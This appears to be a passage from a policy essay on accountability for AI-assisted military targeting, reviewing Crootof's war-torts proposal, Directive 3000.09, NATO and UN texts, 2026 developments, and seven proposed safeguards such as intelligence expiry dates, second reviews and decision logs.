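Some suppliers also try to limit how armies use their products. *Testing the Limits* (Shoker and Dorsey, 2026) describes the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic that began in February 2026 as a contest over who sets the legal, ethical and safety limits of military AI. A company that can refuse a use takes on some responsibility for the uses it permits. But it is not a dependable safeguard, because it can lose the customer by refusing.

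### Crootof's case against the institution

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026), law professor Rebecca Crootof thinks that blaming either the software or the last person to approve a target misses the main cause. She compares the Minab strike with two American strikes in Afghanistan, one that killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015 and another that killed ten civilians in 2021. In both Afghan strikes, operators read ambiguous information as confirming what they already believed. The government called one a "tragic incident" and the other a "tragic mistake". Both went wrong without AI, and Crootof expects such errors to happen faster and more often with it.

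She also argues that the Pentagon knew how to prevent many of them. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. From 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan and a policy to reduce civilian harm and hired about 166 people to carry them out. The department's current leaders then abolished the programme, so on her account the decisive choices were made long before anyone opened the Minab file.

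The argument about what leaders knew is strong, because the studies and the staff already existed. It is less certain that the programme would have prevented this strike, since it was never tested in a war with a thousand targets on the first day. In a supporting example, Crootof writes that Aegis mislabelled the Iranian airliner as a fighter, but the official investigation found that a crew member had entered that label. This only slightly weakens her main point, because confusing displays and standing orders also contributed to the error.

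Blaming an institution is also difficult, because a court-martial cannot try an organization such as the Pentagon. Cutting a civilian protection office may be a bad decision without being illegal. Somebody still has to identify the official who made the cut and the commander who set the strike rate, and ask each what they expected to happen. A legislature is better suited than a criminal court to examine such choices, if it can compel answers.

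In *War Torts*, Crootof (2022) accepts that nobody should face criminal liability for a wartime act unless they acted wilfully, but points out that this leaves a loophole for accidents. She proposes to close it with tort law, which lets victims claim compensation for a wrong without proving a crime, rather than with more war crimes trials. States would have to pay for civilian harm in armed conflict whether or not the attack was lawful, and war crimes trials would continue alongside.

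With this change, the packers' families would have to prove that a coalition missile caused the deaths, but not that the captain was careless or the major reckless. Nobody would need to explain how the software ranked the warehouse, so secrecy about the model could no longer defeat the claim. *Implementing War Torts* (Crootof, 2023) works through the details states would have to settle, including how serious the harm must be, how to prove causation and which defences to allow.

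The most obvious objection to a compensation scheme that doesn't require states to admit guilt is that states would have to agree to it, and those that bomb most often would pay most. But such a scheme might suit them, since experience suggests that they are more willing to pay than to admit guilt. The United States, for example, paid compensation over Iran Air Flight 655 without admitting guilt. There is also a risk that states would treat civilian deaths as a routine expense and payment as permission to cause them. Nor would payment give families an explanation from a named person, if they want one.

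It is also unclear how much more careful states would become if they had to pay compensation. An armed force that hits the wrong building with a cruise missile already loses roughly $2 million, and that has not been enough to guarantee a ten-minute check. If the compensation came from the national treasury, the headquarters that set the quota of 30 files an hour would lose nothing by keeping it. The incentive would be stronger if the money came out of the defence budget and the government published the cause of the error with each payment, because legislators could then see how often old photographs led to errors.

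## Rules meant to keep people in charge and answerable

Many states have promised that people will stay in charge of military AI, though states have not agreed to pay for every civilian they kill by mistake. Their official texts are good evidence of what governments are willing to sign but much weaker evidence of what happens in a headquarters, so it helps to ask whether an inspector could detect a breach of each promise.

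### Weapons, software or both

The most detailed American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Semi-autonomous weapons engage only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapon systems.

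It is unclear whether that excludes targeting software. The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon allows for functions such as showing operators possible targets and ranking selected ones, which is close to what Maven does. But Maven is software, and the missiles belong to other programmes. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where AI that proposes courses of action would fall. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* (2026) argues for treating the software-run chain from detection to strike as a weapon system in its own right. Even then, Maven would probably count as semi-autonomous and avoid the toughest requirement, approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding. It would still need realistic testing and certified operators.

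The drafters also had a different kind of accident in mind when they defined an "unintended engagement" as force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to target. A missile that veers into a market easily fits this definition. Lawyers could argue either way about the warehouse case, in which the missile hit the building the commander had chosen but the commander was wrong about what it was.

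NATO's six principles of responsible use, which allies adopted in 2021, and the 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy apply to defence AI in general. Neither is legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), is narrower. It covers weapons that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention, so it does not apply if an officer approves each strike, as in the warehouse case and probably at Minab.

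| Text | Decision support | Human role | Automation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Only as part of a weapon system | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Not named |
| NATO principles (2021) | Included | Clear human responsibility | Not named; "bias mitigation" concerns applications and data |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Included | "Context-informed judgments" by trained staff | Train people to reduce it |
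| UN expert group's drafts (2025–26) | Excluded | Human judgment and control | Detect, correct or mitigate it "as much as possible" |

Only the Political Declaration both covers decision support and names automation bias. Under it, states should train everyone who uses military AI or approves its use, which includes commanders as well as analysts. The directive does not mention automation bias, which is odd because Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official assigned to update it in 2022, also runs experiments on the subject. It does partly address the problem by listing "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure and requiring screens that trained operators can readily understand.

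### Which promises an inspector could check

The phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no agreed definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the setting. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew facing a missile and a staff planning to bomb a warehouse need different rules. But an inspector cannot prove that an army breached an undefined standard. An army could keep the flexibility and still write down, for each use, how many minutes and which sources a reviewer must have.

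Officials sometimes describe Directive 3000.09 as stricter than it is. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told the news site NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The directive never uses that phrase, and it sets out how to get approval for weapons that select and engage targets by themselves. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* had already corrected the same mistake about the 2012 version. Canada's 2024 strategy does require a human in the loop for lethal force.

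Training is easier to check because the military services must certify that operators know a system's capabilities and can use it with appropriate judgment, and an inspector can ask to see the certificate. But as the Patriot case showed, certified operators may still lack that knowledge or judgment.

The directive calls for testing in realistic conditions, including against enemies who adapt. It requires the risk of unintended engagements to fall only to "acceptable levels", without giving a figure. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review of autonomous weapons in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and make its reviews transparent. It also pointed out that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in drone strikes.

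The commitments on traceability mostly serve people inside the military. Under the directive, "relevant personnel" must be able to audit a weapon's technologies and data sources, and the Political Declaration has a similar provision for defence personnel. A general could use such an audit to find out why a warehouse was on the list, but the wholesaler's family could not. A UN draft from the summer of 2026 required predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability, and the ICRC (2026) thought these requirements would help implement the existing ban on indiscriminate attacks.

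Project Ploughshares' *Charting the way forward*, a Canadian comparison of allies' principles, concludes that the real test of such commitments is the behaviour that follows. This conclusion applies to all four texts.

### The position at the end of 2026

American policy put more emphasis on speed during the year. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces to become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force". Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that Hegseth also ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their models.

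On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. By early December, about three months after the deadline, the Pentagon had published no replacement, so outsiders could still hold it only to the 2023 text.

The memorandum declares commanders and agency heads "responsible and accountable" for obligations about free speech, surveillance and Americans' privacy, but that clause does not mention people abroad killed by mistake in a strike. Nguyen and Horowitz, of the Council on Foreign Relations, assessed a memorandum that leaves accountability to the chain of command rather than to outside regulators. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including from targeting recommendations. He was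 treating recommendations as a possible cause of deaths, which the 2023 directive barely does.

*Not our role* (Gülen, 2026) describes a memo of 9 March in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg planned to make Maven a permanent "programme of record", with stable funding over several years, by the end of September. The plan moved oversight to the Pentagon's chief AI office and put the Army in charge of future contracts. Palantir's British head, Louis Mosley, said that the military was accountable for using the software in combat. If so, the Army can act on that accountability by requiring a warning about old intelligence in the next contract, rather than relying on the supplier to add one.

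The UN experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It covers human judgment and control, risk reduction and accountability, but states disagree about how much it requires. In the transcript of the preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia insists that each state should choose its own forms of human control. Austria complains that a few delegations had important paragraphs deleted at the last minute. Turkey stated for the record at the United Nations that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control.

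The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Under the consensus rule, opposition from the United States, Russia and others blocked one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), although campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to binding rules. The experts instead have 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument, and states will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Even a binding instrument would probably not cover decision support.

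Other talks produced weaker commitments. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries at the third summit on responsible military AI, held in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, endorsed a non-binding declaration, but the United States and China did not. In November, Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in any written statement from the talks. According to the columnist Catherine Thorbecke, China's account called for keeping AI "always under human control". Even a signed agreement in Bessent's terms would have changed little in the cases that worry critics most, because an officer who spends 20 seconds on each name is still involved in the decision.

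### Seven safeguards

A headquarters could adopt more specific measures without waiting for diplomats. The evidence for them is uneven, and they deal with different failures.

Operator training is meant for users who do not know which tasks their software does not do, like the staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag stale records. Kahn argues that armed forces are well placed to provide it because few other organisations can control their users as closely through doctrine and drill. There is little evidence that training works, because neither the West Point experiment nor Tao's tested whether it helps people tell good advice from bad. A good course would mix wrong outputs with correct ones that look odd and score trainees on telling them apart. It would also fit the user standards that CSET's researchers recommend.

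Training does not slow decisions in war. One eight-hour day of training for each of Maven's 20,000 users would take 160,000 hours, about what 80 people work in a year. The services would have to answer for a weapons certificate that did not account for known blind spots, but someone would first have to decide that the same duty applies to Maven.

Realistic testing catches software that works only in the conditions its developers trained it for, such as the Maven models that failed in snow. But the Army's handling of its Patriot tests showed that a test is of little use unless a named official must act on the result. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, says "realistic simulations" can indicate only how simpler systems will behave.

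Testers should evaluate targeting software and the staff who use it together, by planting outdated files among real ones. If reviewers caught all of 20 planted errors, their true miss rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 1%, they would have to catch every one of about 300 planted errors. This testing would delay fielding but would not slow strikes. If it were skipped, the official who approved fielding would be answerable. Whoever proposed the Pentagon budget request might be too, because Liang reports that it would cut the operational test office's funding by two-thirds.

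A second review catches a first reviewer's mistake only if the second reviewer does not make the same one. Suppose each of two reviewers misses 20% of wrong targets. If their misses are unrelated, only 4% of wrong targets get past both. If half of the first reviewer's misses come from an old photograph that would mislead anyone, 12% get past both. The second reviewer should therefore use a different source and should not see the software's label or the first reviewer's answer. Experiments in which people answered before seeing advice had mixed results, so hiding the label makes more sense for a reviewer whose job is to catch errors than as a rule for everyone.

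The second review roughly doubles the staff time for each file. The commander who approves the attack can insist on this review, and should have to explain why if it was not done.

Limiting the number of targets per reviewer addresses a lack of time, which neither scepticism nor training can fix. The accounts from Gaza suggest that reviews can become much shorter when commanders want more targets. No published study shows the rate of review at which military reviewers stop catching errors, so any specific limit would be a guess until a headquarters tested its own staff.

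Of the seven rules, this one slows work the most. Cutting the rate from 40 files an hour to six, or ten minutes per file, requires nearly seven times as many reviewers or reduces output to about a seventh. Reviewers could also wait out the ten minutes without reading anything. But a limit makes responsibility unusually clear, because somebody has to set it, and raising it during a campaign is a decision that an investigator can find.

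Expiry dates on intelligence are meant to prevent the failure reported at Minab. Once an entry passed a certain age, the software would block the target until someone had checked it again or a named officer had overridden the block. This would have stopped the warehouse file. No army has published a trial, but the mechanism is so simple that the case for it is stronger than for most of the other rules.

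A few analysts could keep a large list current. If a database held 10,000 buildings and each entry expired after 90 days, staff would have to renew 111 entries a day. At ten minutes each, that is under 19 hours of work a day, or three analysts. Getting enough new images is harder, and a new image of a roof may not show what is underneath. An analyst could also renew the date without looking at anything, so the entry should record what she looked at. The agency that owns the database would be answerable for letting entries lapse, and an officer who overrode the block would be answerable for that strike.

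Decision logs help investigators explain an error and find others like it, though they do not prevent the first one. The Vincennes tapes are the best evidence of their value. Liang describes a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill that would require autonomous weapons and military AI to keep records of "target selection data and logic" and would create a repository of failures and near misses.

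The draft's wording covers the machine better than the reviewer, but a log should record the actions of both. Automatic logging takes almost no time, though an enemy who stole the logs would learn a good deal about intelligence sources. Reviewers who know their actions are logged may also click on images without examining them. The programme office would be at fault if the software didn't record the reviewer's actions, and the commander would be at fault if someone deleted the record.

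Of these measures, only published investigations let outsiders check the rest. They address the kind of secrecy that still surrounds the Minab strike. Little evidence shows that publication makes armed forces safer. The Patriot findings were public, and Hawley still found similar errors in later tests. But without publication, relatives and legislators must depend on leaks. Publishing investigations does not delay strikes, and officials can remove sources and methods from the text, as the Pentagon did with the Vincennes report. The defence secretary could set a deadline for publication and would be the obvious person to answer for missing it.

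### When delay costs lives

Commanders have a serious objection to most of these rules, which is that checks take time. Spending ten minutes checking a rocket launcher may give the launcher's crew time to fire, and the people they fire at are often civilians too. Air defence crews may have less than a minute. Nobody would want a review board to delay a threat warning to an aircrew. Kahn adds that requiring human control can burden people already under stress and so make accidents more likely. Adversaries are also speeding up. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that American rules must account for what adversaries will bring to the battlefield, and that any policy may be out of date within six months.

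The strength of the objection depends on the target. Suppose 2% of proposed targets are wrong, a strike on a wrong one kills nine civilians, and a ten-minute check catches 80% of the errors. The check then saves an average of 0.144 lives per target. Now suppose that a rocket salvo kills ten people. If a launcher has an even chance of firing during those ten minutes, waiting loses an average of five lives, far more than the check saves. For rockets in a warehouse, the delay might raise the chance of a salvo by only one in 10,000, an average loss of 0.001 lives. The lives saved and lost are equal when the delay adds about a 1.4% chance of a salvo.

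The numbers are invented, and the law does not allow a commander to decide by arithmetic. It does allow for urgency, because it requires precautions that are feasible in the circumstances. The calculation mainly suggests that one speed limit for all targets would be a mistake. Buildings should get every check, and a launcher about to fire should get only the checks that fit in the time.

Rushing systems into service also creates military risks. Gallego warned that a friendly-fire incident could lead an ally to restrict American access to bases or airspace, and that an enemy might try to cause such an incident by manipulating hastily fielded systems.

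An exception for urgent targets would be easy to abuse. On the first day of a war, a commander under pressure could call almost anything urgent, even a building that has stood for decades. The officer who claims the exception should therefore have to record their name, the time and the reason. If investigators later found that 900 of 1,000 targets had been logged as urgent, most of them buildings, they could start by questioning the officers named in the log.
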